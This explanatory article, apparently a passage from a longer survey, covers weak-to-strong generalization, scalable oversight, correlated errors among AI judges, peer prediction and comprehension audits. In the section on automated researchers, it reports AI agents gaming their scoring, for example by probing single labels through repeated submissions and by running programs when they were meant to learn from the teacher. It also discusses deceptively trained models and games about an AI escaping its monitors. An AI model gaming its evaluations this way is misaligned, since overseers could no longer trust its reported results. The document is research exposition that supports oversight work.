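The last row is the most worrying, because RLHF relies on a reward model to predict people's preferences. Students also picked up more of their teachers' mistakes as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more of the gap, but a developer needs correct answers to know when that moment is.

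### Small models are not people

Burns and colleagues list two main ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, since they learn from human writing, so they could easily learn to reproduce human mistakes. A model that did this would be the human simulator from ARC's story about the vault. The students in the experiments had no practice at imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors.

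The students' earlier training data also probably included human discussions of similar questions. A superhuman model's best knowledge might never have appeared in anything people wrote, which could make it harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this, using an old image classifier as the teacher and students that had learned from images without labels. The students still did much better than the classifier.

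They did not test what happens when a developer uses a student as a reward model and trains another system to score well on it. That system might find and exploit the student's remaining errors, as the models trained on human approval did.

Later research, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), has mostly kept the three-step design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues used it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) to study where the student's improvement comes from. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found that students improved more when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. When the teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, so the teacher had taught it some things that the ceiling model had not learned.

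This makes the usual ceiling too low. On average, the teachers scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, so the students recovered about 46% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. A student that combined everything its teacher and the ceiling model got right would have scored 89.2%. Measured against that score, the students recovered only a third of the gap. The result is mildly encouraging for human teachers, who presumably know some things that a superhuman model does not, such as what they want from it.

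### Agents that improved the method

Anthropic has since given the problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two researchers spend seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which chat replies people prefer. The best one recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days, sharing their findings, and recovered 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000.

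The 97% probably overstates how well the method works. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on that particular test. Some changed one answer at a time to see from the score which label was correct. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked instead of learning from the teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, although they had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on.

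The researchers also tested the agents' methods outside the original experiment. The best one worked on mathematics and coding tasks too, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. A third, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and uses the student's own predictions to correct them. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could be chance. The model's own predictions were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspect that better elicitation would have helped.

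The agents could progress so fast because a program with the correct answers scored every attempt. Nobody could provide that score for a method meant to supervise a system on questions people can't answer.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Burns and colleagues found that a wider gap hurt students' performance on chess puzzles but not on language tasks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of the gap more directly, using games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. Language models played both roles, and each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent.

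They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability. If a model is too weak to understand a game, a little more ability doesn't raise its rating. Above some threshold, its rating rises roughly in a straight line with ability until the model plays perfectly. In one simple game, for example, players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. Once a model has found the winning strategy, more general ability doesn't raise its rating.

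The main experiments used four games. From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's success | Success by acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a secret villain | 13.5% | Almost none |
| Finding a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | Almost none |
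| Role-play about an AI trying to escape its monitors | 9.4% | Almost none |

Debate ranked first mainly because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. An overseer who is right 51.7% of the time has learned almost nothing from the debate, so debate did poorly too.

The trends are more favourable to debate. Judges improved as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them, perhaps because each debater's extra skill cancels out the other's. In the programming game, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did. Stronger models more often produced a working flaw, but their working flaws were no harder to spot.

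General ability means a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which partly measures style, so a 400-point gap may overstate or understate the real difference in ability. The researchers also told the models to play the opponent's role, and a model that had learned during training to deceive might play it better.

### One big step or several small ones

Instead of supervising a much stronger system directly, a weak overseer might do better to supervise a slightly stronger one, then use that system to supervise a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues worked out when such a chain works better than a single step. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

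In one example game, the overseer and its opponent each gain one rating point for each point of general ability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two are equally able. The final system is 800 points more able than the first overseer.

| Steps | Overseer's rating lead at each step | Success at each step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
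| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. Without the 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 1.0% of the time and two steps 0.8%, so the chain slightly lowers the success rate. Chains therefore help most in games that favour the overseer when both sides are equally able. This fits the mixed results that Burns and colleagues got from intermediate models, which helped a lot on chess puzzles, a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

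The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that each success produces an overseer that people can fully trust. If every model in the chain misses the same kind of problem, adding more such models will not help.

### Mistakes that models share

Models from different companies make the same mistakes surprisingly often. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

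Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this. If the key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. But a model that serves as judge has only its own beliefs to check answers against. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accept the mistakes they share, and underrate stronger ones, because they reject correct answers they don't know.

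Goel and colleagues measured whether judges also favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure has to allow for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each 90% accurate on yes/no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

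In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from a larger Meta model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Meta's model had done better, scoring 51% to the small model's 41%.

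In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The finding is only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its ability. If the trend continues, AI judges will make more similar mistakes as people come to depend on them more.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is about

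k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges on questions about how two sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

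Results were similar for legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Scoring answers without an answer key

Peer prediction tries to get useful information from several models without asking anyone which answer is right. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from economics. A small model, the predictor, estimates how likely another participant is to give a certain answer. It then sees the answer of the model under evaluation and revises its estimate. The score is

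log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

If seeing the answer raises the predictor's estimate from 20% to 40%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the estimate falls to 10% instead, the score is −0.69. The idea is that an honest, well-informed answer better helps the predictor guess what others will say. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so she can score well even when most of them disagree with her.

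The predictor can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores from a predictor with only 135 million parameters. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on rewards from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

Peer prediction also got better at separating honest from deceptive answers as the gap in size grew, and it still worked when participants were more than 100 times the predictor's size. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself, so it relies heavily on the answer it is given, and its predictions worsen more when that answer is misleading. Size is only a rough measure of ability, and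 all these models were well below the 2026 frontier.

The theory shows that honesty is a participant's best strategy if the others are honest too. It assumes either that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers relate, or that there are many participants and predictors with varied beliefs. It doesn't cover participants who collude. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers earned higher scores than honest ones when at least half were deceptive. A smaller predictor did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

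Shared mistakes are a problem for this method too. It rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so if all the participants believe the same falsehood, a model can score well by repeating it.

The scores were also least reliable where people most need them. Their correlation with accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer anyway, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that higher scores tended to go with less accurate answers.

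### Use in production

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* says that no leading developer is documented as using scalable oversight in production, but whether that is right depends on what counts as such use. Anthropic tested the agents' method on its production training system, but this was a trial that brought no clear gain. OpenAI used CriticGPT to find errors in ChatGPT's training data, which is closer to practical use. The paper also describes automatic reviews of AI-written code at Anthropic, and cites an OpenAI researcher who says staff have to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. So developers do use AI to oversee AI, but these examples don't show that they use a tested procedure such as debate, or that they know how often the AI reviewers are wrong.

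The paper argues that there will be more AI-written work than humans can oversee long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Public software projects show some signs of strain. The paper examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations and found that regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use and 46% for other code. Reviewers therefore seem to write about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line need not mean less understanding, and the organisations' private projects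 may differ.

The proposed remedy is for independent auditors to test the staff. They would choose a piece of research, call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for up to about 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence. The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one person would have to understand each important part, including the design, the code and the reasons for the main decisions. Nobody would have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field knows.

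If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team could explain it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release anything. If staff don't understand a quarter of the company's projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If the share is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

No company has tried this, so nobody knows how consistently auditors would grade or how much work they would interrupt. The test is feasible only while people can follow what AI systems produce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they could understand their agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. They expect such methods to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results. A team that used a method nobody could explain would then fail the audit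 even if the method worked.
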